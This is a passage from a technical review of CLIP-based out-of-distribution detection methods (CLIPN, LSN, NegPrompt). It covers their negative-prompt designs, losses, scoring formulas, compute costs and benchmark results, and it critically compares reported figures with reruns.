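Wang and colleagues trained the "no" encoder on CC-3M, about 3 million captioned web images, for ten epochs on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. Each batch had 2,048 images, so training took about 15,000 updates. They used the model from the last epoch instead of choosing the best one, which avoids selecting a model by its test results.

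Training a second text encoder takes far less work than training CLIP itself, but far more than learning a prompt. The text encoder in the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP has 37.8 million parameters, while CoOp's shared prompt has 8,192.

CLIPN takes less time and memory to train than full CLIP mostly because its image encoder is frozen. Training still runs every image through the encoder but doesn't compute gradients for it. In the 2023 measurements with ViT-B/32, a training step with 16 images took 0.14 seconds for CLIPN and 0.22 seconds for CLIP. With the larger ViT-L/14, CLIPN took 0.24 seconds and used 6.6 GB of memory, while CLIP took 0.58 seconds and used 18.9 GB. At 64 images per step, full training of the larger model ran out of memory on these cards, while CLIPN needed 8.3 GB.

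Once trained, CLIPN requires almost no extra computation to run. The text encoders process the class names only once, and the user can store the resulting vectors. For ImageNet-1K, the second encoder adds 1,000 stored vectors of 512 numbers each. Comparing 16 images with these vectors takes 0.016 billion operations, while encoding the images takes 141 billion.

### Results on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR

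On the standard ImageNet-1K test with ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues obtained the following results in 2023, using learned "no" prompts and averaging over three training runs:

| OOD set | FPR95, competing-to-win | FPR95, agreeing-to-differ | AUROC, competing-to-win | AUROC, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 28.58% | 23.94% | 90.88% | 95.27% |
| SUN | 31.64% | 26.17% | 89.38% | 93.93% |
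| Places | 37.55% | 33.45% | 86.85% | 92.28% |
| Textures | 56.59% | 40.83% | 78.28% | 90.93% |
| Average | 38.59% | 31.10% | 86.35% | 93.10% |

With agreeing-to-differ, CLIPN improved on MCM's 2022 results in both FPR95 and AUROC on all four OOD sets. On average, its FPR95 was 11.64 points lower and its AUROC 2.34 points higher, although the two methods started from different CLIP models. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported better results on the same four sets with a method based on negative words, with an FPR95 of 26.92% and an AUROC of 93.83%.

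Competing-to-win did less well. Its average FPR95 was about 4 points lower (better) than MCM's, but its AUROC was more than 4 points lower (worse), so it lets through more OOD images than MCM at stricter thresholds. Some OOD images evidently match the ordinary text for their best class much better than the negative text. The "no" probability of a single class is therefore not a reliable score by itself, and CLIPN's advantage depends on combining it with the class probabilities.

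Wang and colleagues give two sets of figures for the improvement over earlier methods. In the full paper's abstract and their university's record of the paper, the margins are at least 2.34 points of AUROC and 11.64 points of FPR95, which match the results table. In another copy of the abstract for the same 2023 conference, the margins are 1.1 and 7.37 points.

The smaller figures probably come from an earlier draft. xmed-lab, the group that released CLIPN's code, credits reviewers at two 2023 conferences with significantly improving the paper, but does not explain why the figures changed. If the smaller margins were also measured against MCM, they would correspond to an AUROC of about 91.9% and an FPR95 of about 35.4%. These don't match the version with handwritten prompts, which has an average AUROC of 91.5% in the final paper.

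The released models perform slightly better than the paper reports. In three runs before the 2023 release, xmed-lab measured an average FPR95 of 29.46% and an AUROC of 93.45% with agreeing-to-differ, and attributes the improvement to an additional "no" prompt that averages the learned ones. But FPR95 averaged over the four OOD sets was 32.8% in the first run, 26.0% in the second and 29.6% in the third. The gap between the best and worst runs is about four times the improvement over the paper, so the extra prompt may have contributed little.

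In 2023, Wang and colleagues also tested CLIPN with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, using ViT-B/32. Agreeing-to-differ averaged an FPR95 of 47.75% over three OOD datasets. The next-best method, an older score for ordinary image classifiers called ODIN, averaged 57.48%. ODIN had the lower FPR95 on two of the three datasets. CLIPN's lead on average came from the third, CIFAR-10, where its FPR95 was 47.99% and ODIN's was 91.57%. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs much like those of CIFAR-100, so this comparison depends most on recognising an unfamiliar class rather than an unfamiliar kind of picture.

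All these images show everyday objects, scenes and textures. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether CLIPN would work on specialised data such as medical and satellite images, because researchers had not yet studied CLIP enough on such data. A "no" encoder trained on web captions can't correct for an image encoder that fails to distinguish two kinds of tissue. Wang and colleagues also did not show how to extend CLIPN to locate unknown objects within an image.

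### What each part contributes

In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues trained CLIPN once with only the image–text loss and once with both losses. They also compared handwritten "no" prompts with learned ones. The figures below are AUROCs computed with the agreeing-to-differ score.

| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompts, image–text loss only | 93.08% | 91.61% | 89.52% | 89.83% | 91.01% |
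| Handwritten prompts | 92.75% | 91.55% | 92.15% | 89.65% | 91.53% |
| Learned prompts, both losses | 95.27% | 93.93% | 90.93% | 92.28% | 93.10% |

The text loss uses no images, yet adding it raised AUROC on every OOD set, by 2.09 points on average. Without it, CLIPN was only about 0.2 points above MCM's 2022 result. The loss may help this much because the second encoder starts as a copy of the first. If negated captions start out close to the originals, as CLIP's handling of "not" suggests, the two similarities for each class are nearly equal at first. The text loss directly pushes the embeddings of the two captions apart.

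Learned prompts raised average AUROC by 1.58 points over handwritten ones but lowered AUROC on Textures by 1.22 points. They helped the competing-to-win score more, raising its average AUROC from 81.05% to 86.35%. That score depends entirely on one "no" probability, so it benefits more from a better negative text.

These gains are not much larger than the variation between training runs. In xmed-lab's three runs, average AUROC ranged from 92.6% to 94.3%. The benefit of the text loss is probably real, because it helped on all four sets and Wang and colleagues averaged three runs for each result. The smaller gain from learned prompts is less certain.

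Wang and colleagues' ablations do not include learned "no" prompts with a frozen text encoder, the comparison that would best justify training a second encoder. If that version performed as well, it would be enough to train a few thousand parameters instead of 37.8 million.

After training, Wang and colleagues repeated their check with the CIFAR-10 dog images. They report that the four distributions that overlapped for the original CLIP now separate, and that CLIPN matches images with "no" texts well. They also write that the similarity to "no" cat falls, but they presumably meant "no" dog, because by their own definition a dog image should have a high similarity to "no" cat.

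### Other designs with an extra text model

Before CLIPN, ZOC (Esmaeilpour et al., 2022) also added a text model to CLIP, by attaching a text generator to its image encoder. For each test image, the generator proposes names for what the image might show, and CLIP compares the image with both these names and the ID class names. The negative texts therefore change from image to image, whereas CLIPN has one fixed negative text per class.

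In 2022, ZOC reached an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10, with some of the dataset's classes serving as ID and the others as OOD. CLIPN reached 90.1% in 2023. On CIFAR-100, split in the same way, ZOC scored 82.1% and CLIPN 82.5%. The two groups used different CLIP models, so small differences in these scores mean little. ZOC's main problem is scale. Miyai and colleagues explain that its generator may fail to propose useful names when the list of ID classes is long, as it is for ImageNet.

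No later OOD detector seems to have copied CLIPN's complete second text encoder. In their 2024 survey, Miyai and colleagues called CLIPN the only zero-shot method with auxiliary training. They criticised the resources that training requires but noted that the trained model works across many kinds of images. In 2025, Li and colleagues grouped CLIPN with LSN, NegPrompt and CMA, all of which use learnable prompts meaning "no" or "not". LSN and NegPrompt keep CLIP's text encoder frozen and train only the prompts.

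A still smaller change is to train only the text vectors. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts with the vectors of negative labels, generates artificial images that lie close to the ID classes, and adjusts the vectors of the labels associated with those images. It uses the text encoder only to produce the initial vectors. This takes less compute than training an encoder, but the adjusted vectors are tied to particular labels, whereas CLIPN's encoder can produce a negative vector for any new class name.

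Researchers who wanted CLIP to understand negation in general have mostly retrained its single text encoder. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) introduced ConCLIP, the model that gives nearly the same vector to all negated captions. Like CLIPN, ConCLIP is trained with a frozen image encoder and a negated version of each caption. But its training also adds distractor images, and it uses one text encoder for both the captions and their negations.

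That encoder can replace the original wherever CLIP's text encoder is used. Park and colleagues put their retrained encoder into image generators to test prompts such as "a man not wearing a hat", and *TNG-CLIP* (2025) describes a similar replacement. CLIPN's "no" encoder could not be used this way, because it has never had to encode an affirmative sentence.

A second set of text vectors may not require training a second encoder. Sammani and colleagues compare the internal vectors of captions with those of their negations and extract one direction that represents negation. They shift the vectors in every layer of the frozen encoder along this direction without changing their lengths. Running the encoder once with the shift and once without it would produce a pair of vectors for each class, as CLIPN does. But a single direction for all negated text may not capture what distinguishes "not a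 cat" from "not a truck", a distinction that CLIPN's image–text loss trains for directly.

The closest later relative of CLIPN is CLIPGlasses, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, built for understanding negation rather than for OOD detection. It also leaves CLIP frozen and adds a trainable part that produces a second text vector. This part, the Lens, combines information from the first three layers of the text encoder, which capture grammar, with the final text vector. From "a beach with no dog", it should recover the vector for "dog". Another module, the Frame, uses the image and the text to predict a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The final score is

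$$S = S_{\text{base}} - \lambda \max(S_{\text{neg}}, 0)$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is CLIP's usual similarity between the image and the whole text, and $S_{\text{neg}}$ is the image's similarity to the vector from the Lens, both scaled by CLIP's temperature. A small classifier checks whether the text contains a negation and switches the subtraction off if it doesn't, so ordinary prompts keep their original scores.

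Xiao and colleagues found that ConCLIP was more accurate than CLIPGlasses on the kind of negated captions ConCLIP had been trained on (99.70% against 96.56%), but less accurate on multiple-choice questions about COCO images (25.70% against 34.51%). CLIPGlasses leaves the original encoder unchanged, which seems to help on unfamiliar text, although both scores on the COCO questions are low.

For OOD detection, the difference between the two methods' second vectors matters more than these scores. Given "not a photo of a cat", the Lens should return a vector that matches cats, and CLIPGlasses subtracts that match. CLIPN's negative vector for "cat" has to match the other images in the batch better than the ordinary "cat" vector does, so it can respond to features that cats don't have, such as a tiger's stripes.

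## Learning separate negative prompts for each class

In 2024, Nie and colleagues proposed LSN ("Learn to Say No"), which has the same aim as CLIPN but doesn't use a second text encoder. LSN keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and, like CoOp, learns only the vectors that come before the class name. Each class has three negative prompts, and all classes share one positive prompt learned with CoOp or CoCoOp. LSN assigns labels using only the positive prompt, so its accuracy on ID images matches that of CoOp or CoCoOp.

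LSN trains only on labelled images of the ID classes. A photo of a dog is an example of "dog", but also of "not a cat" and "not a truck". LSN therefore needs no outlier images, but the meaning it learns for "not a cat" is narrow, roughly "like one of the other ID classes". The negative prompt for "cat" can help to reject a tiger only if the tiger has some feature that dogs or trucks have and cats lack.

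Nie and colleagues use a toy problem with three classes to illustrate how this could work. An ordinary classifier recognises class 1 by a single feature, and an unfamiliar object also has that feature, as the tiger has the cat's ears. A negative classifier for class 1 has to find a different feature that images of the other two classes have and images of class 1 don't. If the unfamiliar object has this second feature as well, the two classifiers disagree and the confidence falls.

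### The reversed loss

Write $n_c$ for the similarity between an image and the negative text of class $c$. For an image of class $y$, $n_y$ should be low, because the negative text for $y$ is false of it. The other values should be high. Nie and colleagues get this by reversing the similarities in CoOp's softmax:

$$p_y^- = \frac{e^{(1-n_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{(1-n_c)/\tau}}$$

The loss is $-\log p_y^-$, averaged over the training images. It is small when an image matches the negative text of its own class much less than it matches every other negative text.

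Suppose a photo of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to the negative texts for "cat", "dog" and "truck". At a temperature of 0.05, which Nie and colleagues used in training, $p^-$ is 0.09 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.67 for "truck". Since $p^-$ should be close to 1 for "dog", training lowers the photo's similarity to the negative text for "dog" and raises the other two similarities. It raises the one for "truck" over seven times as strongly as the one for "cat", because the "truck" similarity is the lowest of the three.

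CLIPN's loss compares each caption with its own negation, whereas LSN compares negative texts only with one another and trains the positive prompt with a separate loss. Adding 0.05 to every $n_c$ would therefore not change LSN's loss on the negative texts. This means an image's similarity to the negative text for "cat" can't serve as a threshold for its similarity to "cat" the way it does in CLIPN.

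Thresholds of that kind also work with learned prompts. DualCoOp, a method for naming several objects in one picture, learns a positive and a negative prompt and compares their scores for each class. Nie and colleagues tested it as an OOD detector in 2024, using 100 ImageNet classes and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The average FPR95 was 41.21% for MCM, 23.47% for DualCoOp and 19.70% for LSN, although DualCoOp did better than LSN on Textures.

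### Three prompts per class

An image can fail to show a cat in many ways: it may have wheels, hooves or feathers. Nie and colleagues therefore learn three negative prompts for each class and add a term to the loss that keeps them apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(t_c^i, t_c^j)\right|$$

Here $t_c^i$ is the text vector of the $i$-th negative prompt for class $c$. The term is 0 when the three vectors of each class are at right angles to one another. Its weight in the total loss is 0.1. Nie and colleagues write the main loss and the detection score for a single negative text per class, and they don't explain how they combine the three negative texts.

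Each negative prompt consists of 16 vectors of 512 numbers. For ImageNet-1K, LSN has to learn

$$1{,}000 \times 3 \times 16 \times 512 = 24{,}576{,}000$$

numbers for the negative prompts. That is 3,000 times as many as in CoOp's shared prompt and about two thirds of the number in CLIPN's second text encoder. "Prompt learning" suggests a small addition to CLIP, but with separate prompts for a thousand classes it comes close to training an encoder.

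### The score

LSN computes the MCM score from the positive prompt and subtracts the smallest value of a second softmax, over the negative texts:

$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} - \min_c \frac{e^{n_c/\bar\tau}}{\sum_j e^{n_j/\bar\tau}}$$

An ID image should match the negative text of its own class unusually poorly, so the subtracted value is small. An OOD image should match all the negative texts about equally well, so the subtracted value stays near $1/C$.

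Nie and colleagues set $\tau = 1$ and $\bar\tau = 5$ for testing. At such high temperatures both softmaxes are nearly linear, and the score is close to

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left[(s_{max} - s_{avg}) + \frac{n_{avg} - n_{min}}{5}\right]$$

The first difference is how far the similarity of the best-matching class name exceeds the average for all class names, as in MCM. The second is how far the similarity of the worst-matching negative text falls below the average for the negative texts. Dividing the second difference by 5 compensates for training the negative prompts at a temperature of 0.05 and the positive prompt at 0.01. At five times the temperature, similarities must differ by five times as much to produce the same probabilities.

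In the earlier example, the best name's similarity was 0.037 above the average for the cat and 0.040 above it for the tiger, so MCM ranked the tiger higher. Suppose the cat has similarities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30 to the negative texts for "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the tiger has 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30. The second difference is then 0.15 for the cat and 0.04 for the tiger. The scores are about 0.022 for the cat and 0.016 for the tiger, so the cat now ranks higher.

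The maximum and the minimum can come from different classes. An image that looks most like a cat and least like "not a truck" would get a high score, even though the first term indicates a cat and the second a truck.

### How much the negative prompts contribute

In 2024, Nie and colleagues tested the parts of LSN separately on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, with the usual four OOD sets. They used CLIP-B/16 and CoCoOp's version of the prompts.

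| Positive prompt | Negative prompts | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (MCM) | None | 32.58% | 94.48% |
| Learned | None | 14.86% | 97.06% |
| None | Learned | 21.94% | 95.47% |
| Handwritten | Learned | 14.58% | 96.73% |
| Learned | Learned, without the term that keeps them apart | 10.73% | 97.73% |
| Learned | Learned | 8.56% | 98.05% |

Nie and colleagues call the version in the fourth row "w/o positive prompts", but it does much better than the negative prompts alone, so it presumably keeps MCM's handwritten prompt.

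LSN's FPR95 is 24 points below MCM's, but only part of that reduction comes from negative prompts. Learning the positive prompt alone removes 17.7 points, and adding negative prompts removes another 6.3. In the opposite order, the negative prompts remove 18.0 points and the learned positive prompt another 6.0. The two kinds of prompt evidently help detect many of the same OOD images, so each one's share depends on which is added first. For someone who already uses CoOp or CoCoOp, the relevant figure is the 6.3 points from adding negative prompts.

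Adding positive prompts alone doesn't produce that gain. In the 2024 tests, FPR95 was 15.21% with three learned positive prompts and no negative ones, slightly worse than with one. The term that keeps the negative prompts apart accounts for 2.2 of the 6.3 points, mostly because of Textures, where it lowered FPR95 from 14.47% to 8.26%.

### Why one negative prompt for all classes failed

CoOp's positive prompt works well when all the classes share it. In 2024, Nie and colleagues tested whether a shared negative prompt also works well, and whether either kind of prompt needs the class name. The table gives results on ImageNet-100 for each kind of prompt used alone.

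| Learned vectors | Class name | FPR95, positive prompts | FPR95, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all classes | Included | 14.86% | 81.27% |
| Separate for each class | Included | 16.61% | 21.94% |
| Separate for each class | Left out | 23.22% | 22.48% |

With a shared negative prompt, the detector accepted 81% of the OOD images, far more than MCM accepts without training. Nie and colleagues explain that negative features are too varied for one prompt to cover. Another possible explanation is CLIP's difficulty with negation. When the classes share their vectors, the negative texts for "cat" and "dog" differ only in the class name. The frozen encoder places a text containing "cat" near pictures of cats, but the loss requires it to be far from them. The 16 shared vectors would have to reverse the effect of every class name, acting as a general "not".

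Shared negative prompts can still work when trained with different losses, as Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

With separate vectors, training can encode what each class is not in the vectors, so the class name hardly matters. Leaving it out raised FPR95 by half a point, compared with 6.6 points for positive prompts. The half-point rise is small enough to be chance, and Nie and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary over repeated runs.

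A user therefore can't make a negative prompt for rabbits by putting "rabbit" after the vectors trained for "cat", because the result would still mostly mean "not a cat". LSN has no vectors for a class until it has trained on images of that class.

### Longer lists and more similar images

On the full ImageNet-1K test, Nie and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 30.22% and an AUROC of 92.96% for LSN in 2024. CLIPN's 2023 results were about the same, at 31.10% and 93.10%. The best LSN result again used CoCoOp, which had an FPR95 of 38.63% without negative prompts.

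Nie and colleagues conclude that LSN is robust to the number of ID classes. Their 2024 figures support this up to 100 classes but not beyond:

| ID classes from ImageNet | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, LSN | False acceptances removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.08% | 76% |
| 20 | 2.60% | 0.62% | 76% |
| 100 | 32.58% | 8.56% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 43.55% | 30.22% | 31% |

Much of the decline comes from the positive prompt, which lowered FPR95 by 17.7 points with 100 classes and by 4.9 with 1,000. In the harder test, with 1,000 classes, the negative prompts lowered it by a further 8.4 points, more than the positive prompt did. The comparison between the two tests isn't quite even, because training for 1,000 classes used half as many images per class.

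In 2024, Nie and colleagues also tested LSN on ID and OOD images from the same source, which differ only in what they show. They used 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and the other 80 as OOD, and averaged the results over five such splits. FPR95 was 79.18% for MCM, 69.38% for CoCoOp and 51.27% for CoCoOp with LSN. This is a large improvement, but LSN still accepted about half of the OOD images, and AUROC rose by only 1.3 points over CoCoOp, to 86.32%.

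LSN works with more than one version of CLIP. In 2024, it lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-100 to between 8% and 13% with three image encoders, compared with 31% to 33% for MCM. With BLIP, another model that compares images and texts, adding LSN to CoOp lowered FPR95 from 39.33% to 32.29%. Nie and colleagues caution that LSN depends on the features of the underlying model, a limit it shares with CLIPN.

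Later papers have reported lower error rates on ImageNet-1K, some with less training. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) reached an FPR95 of 25.40% without training by adding ordinary words to the list of class names. In *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from those words, trained on four images per class and got 22.79%.

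### How many images LSN needs

Nie and colleagues (2024) trained on 64 images per class for ImageNet-1K and 128 for the smaller datasets, whereas CoOp usually uses at most 16. They chose the larger numbers because negative prompts did poorly with few images. When they increased the number from 4 to 128, both positive and negative prompts improved, the negative ones more.

*Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports results for small training sets. It combined LSN with LoCoOp, a variant of CoOp that also learns from the background regions of ID images. The table shows average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K. MCM had an average of 42.61% in the same tests.

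| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 42.38% | 35.09% |
| LoCoOp | 34.94% | 29.47% |
| LSN with LoCoOp | 51.47% | 39.58% |

With one training image per class, LSN did worse than MCM, which uses no training images. With 16 images per class, it was 3 points better than MCM but behind both methods that learn only positive prompts. The negative prompts seem to hurt performance with this few images, since LoCoOp was better without them.

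The number of learned vectors is a likely reason. Every image trains a shared positive prompt to match that image's class, but only the few images of cats train the negative prompts for "cat" not to match cats. *FA* (2025) learns a second positive prompt and shares it across classes, because separate vectors have more parameters and need more data. It reached an FPR95 of 29.07% with 16 images per class, slightly better than LSN with 64.

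Nie and colleagues state that LSN stops improving beyond a certain number of images, and they attribute this to its small number of learnable parameters. LSN has 24.6 million learnable parameters on ImageNet-1K, so that explanation is hard to accept. CLIP's fixed image vectors, which they name as a separate limit, seem a more likely cause.

### Training and running time

Nie and colleagues state that LSN takes twice as long as CoOp to train and to run. They also say it needs less computation than CLIPN, but they give no running times, and their settings make the claim doubtful when there are many classes. LSN computes the image vectors in advance, so most of the computation is in the text encoder, which processes every negative prompt at every update. With the 2024 settings for CoOp, 100 passes through 64,000 ImageNet images in batches of 8 make 800,000 updates. At 3,000 negative prompts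 per update, the text encoder would process 2.4 billion prompts. CLIPN's training involves about 60 million texts and 30 million images.

The same calculation for ImageNet-100 gives 48 million prompts, so the claim is plausible for that dataset. The work grows with the square of the number of classes, because each added class brings both more images and more prompts. Zhu and colleagues also object to the "huge computational cost" of class-specific negative prompts.

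The time needed to classify an image depends on the version. CoOp's prompts are fixed after training, so a user can store all the text vectors and compare each image with 4,000 of them instead of 1,000. CoCoOp's prompts change with every image, so the text encoder has to process all 4,000 again each time. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested negative prompts of their own design and measured 21.5 milliseconds per image with fixed prompts and 936 milliseconds with prompts that depend on the image. LSN's 30.22% on ImageNet-1K in 2024 came from the slower CoCoOp version, but the CoOp version was less than 2 points behind, at 31.97%.

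## Learning negative prompts shared by all classes

LSN needs separate negative vectors for every class, which takes 24.6 million numbers for ImageNet-1K. NegPrompt, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns only two negative prompts and combines both with every class name, as CoOp does with its positive prompt. That takes $2 \times 16 \times 512 = 16{,}384$ numbers, however many classes there are. But when Nie and colleagues tested a shared negative prompt, it failed to detect 81% of OOD images, so it is not obvious why NegPrompt should work.

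Each class still has two negative texts of its own, because the class name in them differs. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes NegPrompt as learning negative prompts "for each ID class", which is true of the texts, but all classes share the learned vectors.

### Two stages of training

NegPrompt first trains one positive prompt with ordinary CoOp, using 16 images per class for 100 epochs, and then freezes it.

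The second stage trains the two negative prompts, which start as copies of the positive one. It lasts 10 passes according to the main text of the 2024 paper and 15 according to its appendix. CLIP's encoders stay frozen throughout, and all the training images come from the ID classes.

At the start of this stage, the negative text for "cat" matches cats exactly as well as the positive text does. Training has to make it match ID images less closely and OOD images more closely, without any OOD examples.

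### What each of the three losses prevents

Write $n_{lj}$ for the similarity between an image and the $l$-th negative text of class $j$, with $K$ classes and $P = 2$ negative prompts. A softmax over the negative texts alone gives

$$q_{lj} = \frac{e^{n_{lj}/\tau}}{\sum_{l'=1}^{P}\sum_{j'=1}^{K} e^{n_{l'j'}/\tau}}$$

The negative-image separation loss is smallest when every ID image spreads this probability evenly:

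$$\mathcal{L}_{NIS} = -\frac{1}{KP}\sum_{l=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log q_{lj}$$

averaged over the training images. It prevents a negative text from simply recognising its own class. Take the cat photo from the earlier example and, for simplicity, a single negative prompt. Since that prompt starts as a copy of the positive one, the photo's similarities to the negative texts for "cat", "dog" and "truck" start at 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. At a temperature of 0.01, the three probabilities are 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003, while the target for each is one third. Training therefore lowers the photo's similarity to the negative text for "cat" and raises the other two.

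Like LSN's loss, this loss compares the negative texts only with one another. Li and colleagues describe it as moving the negative texts away from ID images, but the formula does not require this, because the loss is equally small whether an ID image matches all the negative texts well or all of them badly. The loss would also reach its minimum if every negative text became the same vector, even one unrelated to any image.

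The negative-positive distance loss works against that outcome by keeping each negative text close to the positive text of its class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPD} = -\frac{1}{KP}\sum_{l=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \cos(t^{neg}_{lj}, t^{pos}_{j})$$

A negative text close to "cat" can rival "cat" as a match for a picture of a tiger, while one that matched pictures of cats and tigers equally badly would hardly affect the score of either.

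The negative-negative distance loss keeps the two negative texts of a class from becoming duplicates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NND} = \frac{1}{KP(P-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{l \ne m} \cos(t^{neg}_{lj}, t^{neg}_{mj})$$

Two prompts that began as exact copies would get identical updates and never separate, so the implementation presumably introduces some small difference between them.

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{NIS} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{NPD} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{NND}$. The two distance losses oppose each other. If the two negative texts lie on opposite sides of the positive text, each at an angle $\theta$ from it, these losses add up to $-0.1\cos\theta + 0.05\cos 2\theta$, which is smallest at $\theta = 60°$. Without the negative-negative loss, the minimum would be at $\theta = 0$, where all three texts coincide. The trained angles will differ because the separation loss also acts on the texts and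 the frozen encoder limits where they can lie.

In 2024 Li and colleagues varied the two weights on the full ImageNet-1K test:

| Setting | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.1 and 0.05 | 23.01% | 94.81% |
| No negative-positive loss | 27.06% | 91.55% |
| Negative-positive weight of 1 | 25.80% | 92.93% |
| No negative-negative loss | 26.53% | 92.89% |
| Negative-negative weight of 1 | 25.65% | 93.31% |

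Both distance losses help, but neither is essential. The results table doesn't include a version without the separation loss. The chosen weights are the ones that did best on the four OOD test sets, which makes the main result slightly optimistic. The effect is probably less than a percentage point, because the nearest weights above and below gave results between 23.3% and 24.8%, mostly under 24%.

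### Negative texts in the denominator

NegPrompt's score is MCM with the negative texts added to the denominator:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau} + \sum_{l=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{n_{lj}/\tau}}$$

The maximum runs over the class names only, so a negative text can lower the score but can't become the label.

A negative text works like the fourth entry that separated the cat from the tiger in the earlier example. The cat's similarity to the word "cat" was 0.28 and the tiger's was 0.26. If one negative text has a similarity of 0.24 to the cat and 0.27 to the tiger, their MCM scores of 0.95 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.01 become:

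$$S(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3} + e^{-8} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.94 \qquad S(\text{tiger}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4} + e^{-8} + e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

The cat image's score barely drops because the image matches its own class name much better than it matches the negative text. The tiger image matches the negative text better than any other text.

The number of negative texts also affects the scores. Three classes have six negative texts, and if all six matched this closely, the scores would be 0.86 and 0.06. Li and colleagues don't state the temperature they used for detection. At a temperature of 1, with one negative text, the cat still scores higher, at 0.2594 against 0.2568.

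As in CLIPN, the negative texts also provide the threshold that MCM lacks. If an image's similarity to every class name falls by the same amount, its score falls unless its similarities to the negative texts fall by that amount as well.

The label comes from the frozen positive prompt, so accuracy on ID images can't change. In 2024, CoOp and NegPrompt both had an accuracy of 72.1% on ImageNet-1K.

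### The ImageNet-1K result and a rerun

In 2024, Li and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 23.01% and an AUROC of 94.81% using 16 images per class. CLIPN's FPR95 was 8 points higher and LSN's was 7 points higher, although LSN used four times as many images.

Later in 2024, *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported very different results from a rerun, also with 16 images per class. The table gives FPR95 from both papers.

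| OOD set | CoOp, original paper | NegPrompt, original paper | CoOp, rerun | NegPrompt, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 29.81% | 6.32% | 28.25% | 37.79% |
| SUN | 40.83% | 22.89% | 31.15% | 32.11% |
| Places | 40.11% | 27.60% | 39.12% | 35.52% |
| Textures | 45.00% | 35.21% | 41.86% | 43.93% |
| Average | 38.94% | 23.01% | 35.09% | 37.34% |

The original paper prints a wrong average for CoOp, so the table uses the mean of CoOp's four results. The negative prompts lowered the average by 16 points in the original experiment and raised it by 2 in the rerun. CoOp did about equally well in both, so the discrepancy seems to come from the second stage of training. The CLIP model could be the cause, since the original used weights trained on LAION-2B and the rerun may have used OpenAI's. But CoOp's ID accuracy was nearly the same in both papers, which makes a large difference between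 the models less likely.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues also listed NegPrompt at 37.34%. Their figures match those from the rerun on every OOD set, so they are not a separate measurement.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. They trained NegPrompt on 16 images per class, with its original settings, and averaged three runs. Their "common" test uses OOD images far from ImageNet's classes, and their "hard" test uses closer ones. ImageNet-X divides ImageNet into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes and separates close relatives. For example, the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is OOD. The other two tests use wildlife photos from automatic cameras (iWildCam) and satellite images (FMoW). The figures are AUROCs.

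| Test | MCM | CoOp | CLIPN | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90.52% | 92.38% | 93.76% | 92.73% |
| Hard | 63.72% | 67.54% | 82.51% | 76.91% |
| ImageNet-X | 74.32% | 76.63% | 77.08% | 80.95% |
| iWildCam | 76.42% | 71.35% | 61.60% | 57.62% |
| FMoW | 52.80% | 56.44% | 55.89% | 56.33% |

On the common test, the negative prompts added only 0.4 points to CoOp's result, much closer to the rerun than to the original paper. They added 9.4 points on the hard test and 4.3 on ImageNet-X, where NegPrompt did best of the nine methods that Noda and colleagues compared. One would expect this pattern, because negative texts that stay near the class names help most with OOD images that resemble an ID class, such as the tiger.

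The results on the wildlife photos are a reason not to rely on that. These photos also require telling one species from another, yet NegPrompt came last of the nine methods on them, almost 14 points behind CoOp. Training had raised its classification accuracy on these photos far above untrained CLIP's, but this did not lead to better detection.

NegPrompt does better than CLIPN on smaller images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on four OOD sets: CIFAR-10, Textures, Places and SVHN (house numbers). The average FPR95 is 37.35% for NegPrompt and 52.80% for CLIPN. Most of that gap comes from SVHN, while the two methods are within a point of each other on CIFAR-10.

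### Ablations, run with a tenth of the classes

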